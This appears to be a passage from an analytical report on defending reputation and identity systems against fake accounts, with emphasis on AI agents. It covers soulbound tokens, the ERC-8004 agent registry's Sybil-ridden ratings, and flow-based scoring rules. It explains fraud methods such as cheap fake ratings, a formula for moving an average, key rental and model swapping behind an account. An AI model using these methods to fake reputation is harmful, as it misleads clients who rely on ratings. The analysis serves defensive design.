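Weyl and colleagues left the numbers open, though they greatly affect the risk of theft. Suppose Maya has ten communities, the system picks five, and one member from each of three must agree. A thief would succeed in 26% of attempts with an accomplice in four of the ten communities, and in 74% with accomplices in six. An agent can easily join an online community, so recovery could become a way to steal accounts unless several members of each community have to agree or somebody has to meet the applicant.

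The tokens are also meant to expose Sybils. An invented account will usually hold few tokens, or tokens from other invented accounts. A community holding a vote could therefore ignore accounts without tokens from issuers it recognises, or give less weight to voters whose affiliations are very similar. This is better than just counting endorsements because a reader can check who endorsed the endorsers, but it relies on honest issuers. Weyl and colleagues acknowledged that a conference could sell attendance tokens, and that enough bribes could make a bot look like a well-connected person.

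### What people have built

The cryptocurrency exchange Binance launched what it called the first soulbound token on its BNB Chain in September 2022. According to Binance (2022), a customer who had passed its identity check could create one Binance Account Bound (BAB) token per blockchain. BNB Chain's *BAB Token (SBT) Adoption Insight* (2022) reports that about 337,000 accounts held one after two weeks. Around 60% of those accounts were new, and two-thirds of the new ones had not yet made a transaction.

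For most of the new accounts, then, the token showed that Binance had checked somebody's identity, not how that person had behaved. This makes it closer to a personhood credential. BNB Chain's *How to Integrate BAB Tokens* (2022) presented the identity check to developers as protection against people with multiple wallets. Binance suggested using the token to screen participants in giveaways and votes, but added that it was "not making any representation" about the holders.

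Community badges spread more widely. The Proof of Attendance Protocol (POAP) let people at an event collect a digital badge by scanning a code. It had issued more than 6.7 million badges for over 37,000 organisers by March 2026, when it stopped accepting new organisers, according to ChainCatcher (2026). One of its founders announced on 3 August that it was closing, according to LikeCoin's *Farewell to POAP's Geek Ethos*. POAP had charged commercial clients since 2023 but could not earn enough to continue development.

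Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Proof of Attendance Protocol (POAP) shuts down* points out that POAP badges were less reliable as proof of attendance because holders could sell them. Weyl and colleagues had hoped for a social norm against such sales. POAP's closure is weak evidence about whether a ban on sales would have worked better, since the reported problem was money.

Human Passport, the scheme that adds up many small pieces of evidence, is still growing. By June 2026, 2.18 million accounts had completed at least one of its checks, according to its owner, Holonym Foundation (2026). This includes accounts whose score is too low for any project to accept. Holonym Foundation's *Human Passport* gives the default pass mark as 20 points, though each project can set its own. Holonym argues that a combined score degrades gradually when one check fails, while a system that relies on a single check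 fails completely.

Some of the evidence is weak on its own. Receipts from Uber or Amazon earn four points, according to Holonym Foundation (2026) in its review of 2025. An agent that books rides and orders shopping for its owner will produce these receipts too. Other checks are stricter, and their results expire. For example, people can scan the chip in their passport and receive a free attestation (a signed statement of the result) that lasts three months.

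Immunefi, which pays researchers to find security flaws, requires them to pass a Passport check or pay a one-off fee before they submit a report. This protects reviewers from floods of worthless reports like those that burden open-source maintainers. A funding round for Ethereum security accepted donors who had either 15 points of evidence or a transaction history that Passport's software rated as probably belonging to a human. The second option requires no identity document, so someone who bought an old account with a convincing history might pass.

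### A giveaway under attack

Cryptocurrency projects often attract users with airdrops, which are giveaways of free tokens to many accounts. If each account gets a share, someone with a thousand accounts can collect a thousand shares. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines an airdrop connected with the BAB token. Three of the five authors work in Binance's risk department, which gave them unusually good data but also an interest in showing that screening works.

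Analysts looked for suspicious accounts by hand and with software that groups accounts by similar behaviour. They took back the rewards and let the owners appeal. They counted an account as a confirmed Sybil if its owner did not appeal or a reviewer rejected the appeal. Liu and colleagues excluded exchanges' own accounts and accounts active for more than a year. Of the remaining 193,701 accounts, 23,240 (12%) were confirmed Sybils.

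If only BAB holders could take part, the operators had found a way around the limit of one token per customer. Liu and colleagues do not explain how. The operators may have bought or rented other people's verified Binance accounts. They may also have used the rule that lets a customer cancel a token and create another after 72 hours.

Liu and colleagues then trained a program to recognise the confirmed Sybils from their transactions. *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops* (2022) had already described how accounts controlled by one party behave alike and pass tokens around in regular patterns. For each account, the new program also examines accounts up to two transfers away, in either direction. Typical Sybils get their first funds from a common source shortly before the airdrop, hold slightly more than the minimum needed to qualify, then send the proceeds away and stop transacting.

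About 94% of the accounts the program flagged were confirmed Sybils, and it flagged 92% of all confirmed Sybils. At those rates, it would catch about 21,300 Sybils in a dataset of this size and wrongly flag about 1,300 honest accounts.

These figures measure how well the program agrees with Binance's earlier decisions, so a Sybil that the analysts missed counts as honest, and an innocent owner who didn't appeal counts as a Sybil. The program also learned to recognise operators who were in a hurry. An agent could spend two years making irregular payments from each account and giving each one its own interests, and Liu and colleagues left accounts that old out of the data.

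### The token stays and the controller changes

Banning transfer prevents some abuse. A buyer has to take over a whole account, including its debts and complaints, and can't combine one person's degree with another's employment record. Prost's proposed system for scientific publishing also guards against indirect transfers. Reviewers stake reputation on their judgements, and the system destroys whatever they lose. If the winner received it instead, two accounts could transfer reputation by having one lose to the other on purpose.

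But a blockchain accepts instructions from anyone who has the account's secret key, and the ban does not apply to the key. Selling a key is risky for the buyer, because the seller can keep a copy. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *Liquefaction*, built a system that removes this risk. A protected area inside a processor creates the key, never shows it to anybody, and signs only what the agreed rules allow. Maya could rent out her account for a week. During that week, the renter could use her nursing degree to apply for jobs, and she could not interfere. The blockchain would show no direct sign of the deal. Setting up one such set of rules cost about five cents in October 2024.

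Austgen and colleagues tested the idea on a real token with Flashbots, a company that had issued soulbound tokens to its employees. Flashbots issued another to an account whose key was inside the system. The researchers could then have sold access to the account, but they gave the key to a Flashbots employee instead. The test shows that such rentals are feasible. It does not show that there is any demand for them, or that an unsuspecting issuer would be fooled, since Flashbots knew about the test from the start.

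Issuers can rule out such rentals by demanding a proof of complete knowledge before they issue a token. One proof is enough, because once a person has seen the whole key, the hardware can no longer guarantee a renter sole control. But an owner can still share the key with an employer or a friend, and Ohlhaver and colleagues found that operators on Idena paid for access.

An AI agent's operator can replace the model behind an account while keeping the same key. Suppose an operator runs a bookkeeping agent on a capable model. Over a year, the agent completes 200 jobs, 196 of them without errors, and each client issues a non-transferable token recording the result. When the operator then switches to a cheaper model that makes errors in 15% of jobs, the account still shows the 98% success rate from the first model's work.

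The account, the key, the operator and all 200 tokens stay the same, so a personhood check and a proof of complete knowledge would both still succeed. New clients see a 98% success rate and expect one faulty job in fifty, but they get about one in seven. The average falls to 95% only after 60 more jobs, nine of them faulty. A client who looked only at the last 20 jobs would notice much sooner, which is a reason to count recent behaviour, as Feldman and colleagues proposed. The operator may intend no fraud and only want to save money.

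Clients could ask for tokens that name the model as well as the account. Someone would then have to verify which model did each job and decide whether an updated model still counts as the same agent.

### Can agents keep up rich social ties?

To counter fake accounts, Weyl and colleagues mainly proposed starting with communities they called "thick", such as workplaces, schools and churches, where people meet repeatedly and know one another well. Members would soon notice an impostor and could cancel its token. Weyl and colleagues also suggested that people at a conference vouch for one another's attendance, so that a cheat would have to bribe many of them instead of one organiser.

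This defence relies partly on people's limited time. If a convincing friendship takes an hour a week, someone who plays 20 characters with ten friends each needs 200 hours a week, and a week has only 168. An operator with 20 agents doesn't have this limit. Each agent can remember birthdays, ask about a sick parent and answer at midnight, and the operator's costs rise only with the computing used.

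There is less evidence that agents can already do this undetected. The Zurich accounts persuaded strangers in single exchanges, and Kai Gritun had been active for about two weeks. Neither had to maintain a friendship for years or stay consistent among people who talk to each other about them. But members of a text-only community have few ways to notice an agent, and ties formed there are already poor evidence that an account belongs to a separate person.

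Agents also weaken the argument that nobody would buy an account that its seller could recover. Maya can't sell her memories or her voice along with her key, so her climbing club would notice a stranger. An agent's operator can hand over the software and a record of every conversation. The buyer can then answer the community's questions as well as the seller could, and may be able to block the seller's attempt to recover the account.

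Requiring people to meet in person is still a good defence against software, although an operator can hire people to attend. The requirement also limits the scheme to communities that meet, which excludes many of the online communities the tokens were meant to serve. Members who know that a colleague is an agent can reasonably give it a token for work they value. That token describes the agent's conduct, and a voting system should not treat it as evidence of another person.

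### Privacy and permanent marks

The original proposal made tokens public because that was easy to build. Weyl and colleagues warned that putting everything on a blockchain would reveal too much for many uses. An observer might easily connect the separate accounts someone keeps for family, medical and political matters. Their remedies include storing only hashes and using zero-knowledge proofs. They also describe proofs that convince only the intended recipient, who could have forged the same proof and so can't use it to persuade anyone else.

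But privacy conflicts with other parts of the plan. Lenders need to know about debts that borrowers would prefer to hide, and a voting rule that checks for shared affiliations can't work if voters conceal them. Weyl and colleagues therefore rejected giving holders sole control over what they disclose. They suggested software that forces holders to include negative records, such as unpaid loans and complaints, in every proof, so that an omission would leave a visible gap. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) similarly suggests giving tokens to users who break a protocol's rules, as a warning to others.

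Such marks could follow someone for life, and some will be mistaken or malicious. One alternative is to let people move to a new pseudonym and take only their good records with them. Weyl and colleagues objected that this makes reputation less useful to lenders and makes Sybils harder to detect. They would rather help victims respond, by letting readers see that an accusation came from outside the victim's communities and letting people who knew the victim publicly support them. This might work against a mob of strangers. It would do little if the false accusation came from the victim's own employer or church, because the tokens would make the accuser look well informed.

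They also conceded that lenders and governments could use the tokens to discriminate against disfavoured groups or restrict migration. They replied that existing systems already do such things in secret, and that a new system only has to be better than the alternatives. But the alternatives now include personhood credentials that reveal almost nothing about the holder, so the tokens have a harder standard to meet where a service only needs to count people.

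Permanent marks also deter people like Maya more than they deter operators of AI agents. Maya's degree, jobs and friends are all attached to one account, and she would lose them by abandoning it. An operator whose agent gets a bad mark can retire the account and use a spare. Letting bad marks expire would help Maya, but it would also let an operator leave a marked account unused until its record was clean, then use it again.

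## What happened when AI agents got a public reputation registry?

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for Ethereum and compatible blockchains that lets anyone register an AI agent and almost anyone rate it. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft, *ERC-8004*, so that agents from different organisations could find and hire one another without any existing reason for trust. The public reputation system went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, and a few days later on BNB Smart Chain and Base, where fees are lower.

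### One agent, from registration to rating

The standard defines three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes it. The Reputation Registry stores ratings. The Validation Registry would store the results of independent checks on agents' work, but it was not running on any of the three blockchains in the first months.

Suppose an operator wants to sell a bookkeeping agent's services. The Identity Registry creates a token with a new number, say 4127, and places it in the operator's account. The operator publishes a file with the agent's name, a description and the web address where it takes requests. A client finds the file and sends invoices. The agent's server replies that the job costs $2, and the client resends the request with a signed payment, as in x402, a payment protocol that many agents use. When the books are done, the client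 posts a rating of 95 with the label "quality". The client can attach a file that identifies the payment, but doesn't have to.

The next client can ask the registry for agent 4127's average rating. The request must list the reviewers whose ratings should count, because the standard's designers knew that people would invent reviewers. In an earlier draft on Ethereum's website, they acknowledged that Sybil attacks could inflate the reputation of fake agents. They expected other services to use the registry's public records to work out which reviewers deserve trust. A client without such a service can list every reviewer.

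An agent's owner can sell its token, and the ratings go with it. The registry clears the old payment address after a sale but keeps the record, so ERC-8004 openly allows the sale of reputations that soulbound tokens try to prevent. RNWY's *Agent8* page shows an identity on Base with about 1,200 reviews and six transfers of ownership. The owners may have had innocent reasons for the transfers, such as moving to a new account, and RNWY cautions that such patterns don't reveal intent. A client could compare the dates of the transfers and the reviews, but the average rating alone doesn't show which owner earned it.

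The registry stops owners, and anyone they have authorised to manage an agent, from rating that agent. But it can recognise them only by their account addresses, so the operator of agent 4127 can open a new account, send it a few cents for fees and post a perfect rating from it.

The earlier draft had two more safeguards. Scores had to lie between 0 and 100, and clients could rate an agent only if it had authorised them when it accepted a task. A contributor to the *ERC-8004* discussion on a developers' forum wanted to drop the authorisation, arguing that it inhibited feedback without stopping Sybils. An operator could have authorised its own fake clients, but the rule would have made it harder for strangers to attack a rival's agent with bad ratings. In the live registry, they can do this without hiring the agent.

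### Many registrations, few services

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026. They counted 173,473 agents and about 155,000 ratings.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
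| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most registrations were placeholders or copies. On Ethereum, 53% of agents never had a link to a file, and 446 bulk transactions created nearly half of the agents there. On BNB Smart Chain, most agents had a valid file, but few files listed a service. A total of 49,187 agents, almost all on BNB Smart Chain, had the same description, of an "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation".

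Bulk registration isn't necessarily deceptive. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses, much as a company might set up email accounts for new customers. But the number of registrations is a poor guide to how many agents are operating.

The 3%, 4% and 15% may still be too high, because they count services listed in the files even if those services don't respond. ASPERN, a private data service, reports on its website, *independent evidence and risk intelligence for autonomous capital*, that registrations across a larger set of blockchains had reached 941,317 by October 2026, and that 22% of them had a readable file. When ASPERN tried to contact 2,579 agent hosts, 683 answered.

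### Who wrote the ratings?

A new account needs money for fees, so an operator who creates fifty reviewers usually has to fund all fifty. To find reviewers under common control, Xiong and colleagues traced the first money in each reviewer's account back through intermediate accounts to its original source. They flagged reviewers who shared a source, even if they were on different blockchains. Binance's analysts found a similar funding trail among the Sybils in its airdrop.

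This method can flag honest people because they received money from the same account. This may happen to customers who withdraw from the same cryptocurrency exchange, and it would happen to users whose first fees are paid by the same company. Xiong and colleagues did not count smart contracts (programs on the blockchain that can distribute money automatically) as a shared source, but they describe no similar exception for exchanges.

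The method can also miss Sybils if an operator funds each account from a different source or through a smart contract. In a separate analysis, Xiong and colleagues found an operator on Base who had funded 80 reviewers through one contract. Each reviewer gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 accounts made no further transactions.

The percentages are therefore rough, but the largest groups don't behave like unrelated customers. On BNB Smart Chain, one source funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents. Those ratings made up about three-quarters of the blockchain's total, and 73% of them gave a score of exactly 70.

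Common control means these ratings aren't thousands of separate opinions, but it doesn't prove fraud. A monitoring service might use several accounts to post automated test results, and many of the ratings on Base carry labels about risk, such as "contractrisk". Xiong and colleagues recalculated the scores of agents that had both flagged and unflagged ratings. The flagged ratings had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum, as one would expect from self-promotion, but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, which is odd if operators were praising their own agents.

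Some of the evidence doesn't depend on tracing money. Of the 28,592 agents with ratings on Base, 11,800 had been rated even though they had no link to a registration file, so clients couldn't learn from the registry what these agents did or how to hire them.

Two other analyses of Ethereum support the same conclusion. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) examined the first 10,000 agents registered there. Of these, 628 had ratings but only 67 listed a service, so at least 561 had ratings without listing a service. One client had written 66% of all the ratings.

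*Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post by OB-David on Ethereum's research forum, used data up to 9 June and found that about 95% of agents had no clients on record. Nearly nine in ten of the rest had exactly one. The figures from Xiong and colleagues also imply that about 95% of Ethereum's agents had no ratings. The agreement confirms the counts but not the Sybil flags, which OB-David did not test.

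OB-David also found few ratings of agents by other agents and suggested that people still drive most of the activity. That conclusion is weaker, because an agent can post ratings from an ordinary account that looks like a person's. Agents with more activity on the blockchain had better reputations, but OB-David thinks they may have had more chances to collect ratings. A commenter pointed out that agents may deal with one another outside Ethereum, and OB-David agreed that high fees probably keep activity off it. But dealings missing from the registry don't help a stranger who has only the registry to judge an agent by.

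### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average rating must meet to be reliable when some reviewers are dishonest, and the registry met none of them.

Ratings must first measure the same thing on the same scale. ERC-8004 lets reviewers choose any number and any label, so one registry can hold star ratings, response times and revenue in dollars. On Base, 764 ratings were above 100, and 730 of these recorded revenue. Filtering by label doesn't solve this, because reviewers on Ethereum used the label "review" for both scores out of 5 and scores out of 100. If one client gives 5 out of 5 and another gives 100 out of 100, the two perfect ratings average 52.5. Xiong and colleagues recommend an official list of labels, each with a unit and a permitted range, and one standard label for overall quality. This looks like the easiest fix, and some developers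 have already built partial versions.

A score should also withstand a few hostile ratings. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, one more rating of

(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

moves the average to any target *t*. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero, and the registry accepts numbers far larger than that.

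The old limit of 0 to 100 would have prevented this attack, but an attacker could still raise an agent's average more slowly by adding perfect ratings. Raising the average of *n* existing ratings from *m* to *t* takes *n*(*t* − *m*)/(100 − *t*) ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 would need ten more to reach 90. Most agents have far fewer than ten ratings. Among ratings that appeared to use a 100-point scale, the median agent on each blockchain could reach 90 with one more perfect rating.

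Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the average with the median, or with an average that leaves out extreme values, and limiting how much each reviewer can contribute. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. A median protects an agent as long as honest ratings outnumber false ones. But an attacker on Base could outnumber four honest ratings for less than two cents, so a median gives little protection without a limit on fake reviewers. Other scoring rules, such as the one in *AgentValve* (2026), try different ways of limiting the influence of fake accounts.

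The third condition is that each rating reflects a real transaction. Across the three blockchains, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither a payment record nor a link to a task. Some reviewers might have paid without attaching proof, so Xiong and colleagues checked the payment histories of reviewers on Base. Only 6.2% had ever made a payment of the type that x402 uses there. The others could have paid in another way or used a free service, but probably few of them were ordinary customers.

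Attaching a payment record didn't make a rating more credible either. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings with a payment record came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. The registry doesn't check these records, so reviewers can enter anything. Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring every rating to refer to a payment or task that others can verify. If that is impractical at first, the registry could report verified and unverified ratings separately. The requirement would exclude reviewers who never paid, but an operator could still pay its own agent and get the money back.

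Finally, changing a score should cost more than the attacker could gain from it. On Base, the median agent with traceable income had received $0.70, which is 259 times the cost of a rating. This comparison is rough because past income isn't the same as what a fraudster could steal. Xiong and colleagues did not study whether false ratings had cost any client money.

They suggest making influence more expensive by having reviewers deposit a stake, which a reviewer loses if someone successfully disputes their rating. Another option is to give more weight to reviewers who have paid more, though this would favour large clients and operators who pay themselves large sums. In the *ERC-8004* discussion, the developer of a system called AgentBond proposes making agents post bonds too, and letting two out of three reviewers decide whether an agent loses its bond. AgentBond was running only on a test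 network at the time.

Xiong and colleagues also recommend a standard test of whether an agent is active, so that directories can hide placeholders. They would group reviewers who share a source of funds or a verified identity, and limit each group's influence. Grouping by funds would have counted the 20 reviewers on BNB Smart Chain as one. But it would also group honest reviewers who use the same exchange, and operators would soon learn to fund their accounts separately. Verified identities would be harder to multiply, because an operator would have to recruit people, as on Idena. None of these recommendations has yet been tested against attackers who know the rules.

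### The missing third registry

Independent checks could make up for unreliable ratings. For example, a validator might rerun an agent's calculation and lose a deposit for reporting a false result. But in April, QuickNode (2026), which provides tools for blockchain developers, listed the Validation Registry as still awaiting launch on the main networks. In July, 0G Labs (2026) described the standard as a draft and had deployed only the other two registries on its own blockchain. Developers have proposed extensions such as *ERC-8294*, which would let several validators check the same work.

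Validation alone will not remove the Sybil problem. In the earlier draft, the agent's owner or operator requests the check and names the validator, so a dishonest operator could name an account it controls. A client would still need a reason to trust the validator. Clients might find it easier to judge a few specialised validators than thousands of reviewers, but only for work that somebody can check objectively.

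### What a guarded registry could do

The live registry lets any account rate any agent, and requires no payment, evidence or deposit. On Base, fifty perfect ratings cost about 14 cents. A malicious operator can afford them as easily as an honest one, and can buy more after a fraud, so the record doesn't screen out malicious operators or deter fraud. More users would not fix this, because the attacks also work on busy agents.

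The registry can still be useful to people who already know whose ratings they trust. Five companies that do business together could count only the ratings from one another's accounts. They would gain a shared record, but it would not help them judge an agent that none of them had used.

Strangers need a marketplace that can confirm purchases, and agents on Base already use a system that nearly does this. In the Agent Commerce Protocol, the client's payment stays in escrow until the agent has done the job, and the blockchain records the client, the agent and the release of the money. A registry could accept ratings only from clients in those records. It would first have to match each agent's accounts, because agents in this system are usually paid at a different address from the one they list under ERC-8004.

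Fake customers would then cost more. Suppose the marketplace keeps 5% of each payment. An operator who pays its own agent $20 gets $19 back, so each false rating costs $1, or about 370 times the median cost on Base. Fifty false ratings would cost $50, enough to deter small frauds but not large ones. The marketplace would still have to work out how many separate customers made the payments. ASPERN found that 2,927 constantly active addresses had made 78% of the agent payments it tracked.

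## Which scoring rules can withstand fake identities?

An average rating counts every reviewer equally, so fifty fake customers can outweigh ten real ones. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no formula is safe from fake identities, or Sybils, if it treats all identities alike, even if it gives more weight to reviewers whom other reviewers trust. They also proved that some formulas are safe if they start from an account that somebody already trusts.

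### Copying the whole network

The first result concerns symmetric scoring rules, in which scores depend only on the pattern of endorsements, so renaming the accounts changes nothing. Prost gives the example of PageRank, the formula behind Google's early search rankings, in the version where an imaginary reader sometimes jumps to a random page, with every page equally likely. A rule is Sybil-proof if nobody can improve their score or rank by adding identities.

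Suppose a forum has 100 members and ranks them by who endorses whom. Ann is first and an attacker is 60th. The attacker opens 100 new accounts, one to match each member, and has them endorse one another in exactly the pattern of the real forum. A symmetric rule scores accounts only by their position in the network of endorsements, so Ann and her copy must get the same score. The attacker controls the copy and has therefore moved from 60th place to a tie for first. The only symmetric rules that resist this attack give everybody the same score, which makes them useless for ranking.

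The attack is practical when endorsements are public and cheap. At the median fee, copying all roughly 123,000 ratings in the ERC-8004 registry on Base would cost about $330, plus the cost of registering the copied agents.

A rule that starts from a trusted account can avoid the problem. If Ann computes the scores herself, she knows which account is hers. The attacker can copy her account but can't make her trust the copy. If no real member has endorsed anyone in the copied network, no trust from Ann reaches it. This is consistent with Douceur's result, because the rule relies on knowledge that didn't come from the network's messages.

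These scores differ from one viewer to the next, which is fine for a buyer choosing a seller, but a vote needs one count for everybody. An institution can choose the trusted starting accounts on its members' behalf, but this gives whoever chooses them a lot of power. Prost proposes drawing several sets of starting accounts partly by lot, replacing some of them each year, and using the median result.

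The guarantee also depends on what counts as a gain for the attacker. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) studied networks whose members do work for one another, such as file-sharing systems. They found that the kind of rules Cheng and Friedman approved can fail under a stricter definition of a profitable attack, and proposed stronger requirements.

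### Trust that spreads along friendships

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) used social networks to stop Sybils from outvoting honest users. A later method, SybilRank, is meant for the operator of a social network, who picks some accounts known to be honest and follows short random walks from them, moving from friend to friend. An account scores higher the more often walks end there, after adjusting for how many friends it has.

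Suppose 1,000 honest members have ten friends each, and only five friendships connect them to an attacker's Sybils. At each step, a random walk among the honest members has about a 0.05% chance of crossing to the attacker's side, so about 0.5% of ten-step walks end there. Five Sybils could share that 0.5% and each score about as well as a typical honest member. A thousand Sybils would share the same 0.5%, so each would score about 1/200 as much as an honest member. The attacker can therefore raise its total score by befriending more honest members, but not by opening more accounts.

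These methods assume that friendships between honest people and Sybils are rare. If half of the 1,000 members accepted a friend request from one of the attacker's agents, up to 39% of the walks would end among the Sybils. At 39%, a thousand Sybils would score on average nearly two-thirds as high as honest members. Agents that can hold friendly conversations with hundreds of people at once make it much easier to get that many requests accepted.

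The methods also assume that honest members are well connected to one another. Prost notes that attacks at the edges of a network, where connections are sparse, can defeat these methods. Honest people at the edges can also be mistaken for Sybils, because a real community with few outside connections looks much like a cluster of fake identities.

### Following the money

A payment is harder to fake than a friendship if the money goes to somebody the attacker doesn't control. Feldman and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to file-sharing networks by computing reputations from the maximum flow between members, as Traupman describes. Bazaar, a 2011 system, applied maximum flow to online marketplaces. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to AI agents that buy services through x402.

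The Anduin system needs no reviews. It draws a graph with buyers on one side and service providers on the other, and links each buyer to the providers they have paid in the past 90 days. To rate a provider that is unfamiliar to a buyer, it looks for other buyers who have paid both that provider and one the first buyer already uses. Each link works like a pipe whose capacity is the amount paid. The provider's score is the most that could flow to it from the first buyer through the pipes.

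Suppose a buyer has paid $6 to a translation service and $4 to a weather service. The two pipes leaving the buyer carry at most 10 in total, so no unfamiliar provider can score above 10. Another customer has paid the translation service $5, the weather service $1 and a mapping service $8. The mapping service scores 6, because 5 can flow through the translation service and 1 through the weather service.

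Suppose an attacker wants its own fake service to score 8. It can create a Sybil and have it pay the fake service $8, which costs only the transaction fee because the attacker receives the money. But nothing flows to the Sybil until the Sybil has also paid the translation and weather services, and the attacker doesn't get that money back. The Sybil needs to pay them $8 in total, for example $5 and $3. It can't send all $8 to the translation service, because the buyer's pipe to that service carries only 6.

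Using more Sybils doesn't help the attacker. If 800 Sybils each pay one cent to a known provider and one cent to the fake service, the score is still 8 and the payments to real providers still come to $8. At the average fee of 1.7 cents, the attacker would also pay about $27 in fees, instead of the 5 cents in fees for a single Sybil.

Ramji and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If no honest buyer has paid the fake service, every route to it passes through a Sybil's payment to a known provider. The flow can't exceed the total of those payments, so an attacker who has paid known providers *m* dollars can't score above *m*.

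### Two looser scores

The strict score often fails to separate good candidates because several of them reach the same maximum score, which produced ties for 78% of the buyers in the test. Ramji and colleagues therefore tried two variants that give more credit when several customers have chosen the same provider.

Suppose one customer has paid the translation service $8 and a new provider $8, and a second customer has paid each of these providers $1. Under the strict rule, both customers share the first buyer's $6 pipe, so the new provider scores 6. The summed variant lets each customer use the whole pipe separately, so the score is 6 + 1 = 7. The amplified variant doubles the pipe to $12 because there are two such customers, and lets them share it, so the score is 8 + 1 = 9. Under both variants, scores can exceed what the buyer has spent, but an attacker still has to pay real providers at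 least a dollar for each point.

The test used 66 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million, made over 157 days between March and August 2026. Ramji and colleagues calculated scores from payments in the 90 days up to 21 June and checked which new provider each buyer paid first in the next 30 days. They also calculated how much an attacker would need to spend to put a fake provider at the top of every buyer's list, or in the top ten.

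| Scoring rule | Buyers whose next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-ten place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buyers (usage count) | 3.7% | $217,539 | $848 |
| Number of shared customers (collaborative filtering) | 23.2% | $358 | $100 |
| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $1,701 |
| Summed flow | 20.0% | $4,330 | $961 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $1,145 |

With payments weighted differently, the amplified score ranked the next provider first for 23.6% of buyers, the best result among the main tests. Collaborative filtering, the method behind "customers who bought this also bought" lists, did almost as well, so Anduin's advantage is in security. Taking first place under the amplified score costs 20% of what the tested buyers had spent in 90 days, compared with 0.9% under collaborative filtering.

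The 20% applies to an attacker who wants first place on everyone's list. A place in the top ten may be enough if agents compare several providers before choosing, and it costs only 2.8%. An attacker can also target a single buyer. The largest buyer had spent $12,612, and reaching the top of that buyer's list would cost $291, or 2.3% of that amount. This is far more than the $1.86 it would cost under collaborative filtering, but a successful fraud could easily bring in more than $291.

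The real cost to the attacker may be lower still, because Ramji and colleagues count payments to honest providers as lost. An operator that needs translations anyway could buy them through its Sybils and lose little beyond the fees.

The accuracy figures are also weak evidence of quality, because they measure whether Anduin predicted a buyer's next choice, and a buyer can choose a bad provider. The test covered only 813 of the 136,646 buyers active before 21 June. Most of the others made no payments in the following 30 days, and the rest didn't try a provider new to them that at least two buyers had already used.

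The most important assumption is that the attacker controls none of the buyer's known providers. If the attacker owned the translation service in the example, it could pay itself $6 through a Sybil, so a score of 8 would cost it $2 plus fees. An operator could run an honest, cheap service to attract many buyers, then use that service to promote a dishonest one.

Ramji and colleagues did the work at Circle, which sells payment tools for agents and issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most x402 payments. A rating system that uses these payments would make Circle's products more attractive. The researchers' choice of rivals and assumptions about costs therefore deserve more scrutiny than their payment counts, which others can check against public blockchains.

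### Capping what an agent can take

Anduin recommends providers but doesn't limit how much a buyer pays them. *AgentValve*, published in October 2026, uses similar mathematics to decide whether a payment may go ahead. Each agent extends a limited amount of trust to certain others. An agent can pay a stranger only if a chain of these trust links, or several chains together, has enough spare capacity for the payment.

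The system reserves that capacity while the buyer waits for the work. If the buyer is satisfied, the system releases the capacity and adds a direct link from buyer to seller equal to the payment. If the buyer complains, the system removes the capacity permanently. Suppose honest agents extend a total of $20 of trust to an attacker's accounts. The attacker can then hold at most $20 of those agents' unsettled payments at any time, whether it has one account or 10,000. This limits how much an agent can take by cheating a hundred clients before the first complaint appears.

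In the tests, *AgentValve* stayed within its limit with 10,000 Sybils, while limits based on the number or value of positive reviews grew 10,000-fold. An attacker can still do damage as a buyer by making false complaints that use up trust between honest agents. But it must first pay honest sellers to gain trust, and the damage is limited to a fixed multiple of those payments. If chains can have up to six links, each dollar paid can destroy at most $5 of trust.

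The protection would currently block a lot of honest trade. *AgentValve* tested 100 payments on a trust network of 1,055 accounts built from real Ethereum transactions, and 44 failed because the network didn't have enough trust to support them by any route. In larger, denser artificial networks, almost all payments went through when long enough chains were allowed. Approving a simple payment on Ethereum also costs 4 to 21 cents, while the median x402 payment is one cent. *AgentValve* therefore makes more sense for larger orders than for the tiny purchases that make up most of today's agent trade.

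### Ranking by the weakest score

MagMell, a scientific publishing network that Prost proposed in November 2026, would let anyone publish but allow only approved identities to hold a reputation. Readers would assess papers after publication. An author's main score would reflect how much recognition their papers receive from trusted researchers. Several checks could lower that score, for example if the citations come from poorly trusted accounts, if the author cites the same people back, or if most of the author's papers attract no interest.

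MagMell uses the lowest of these results instead of the average. Prost borrows the idea from HIV treatment, where a virus that has become resistant to one drug still has to survive the others. A network of fake accounts can raise an author's citation count, but it also lowers the average trustworthiness of the people citing that author. The higher citation count could make up for the lower trustworthiness if the results were averaged, but not when only the lowest result counts.

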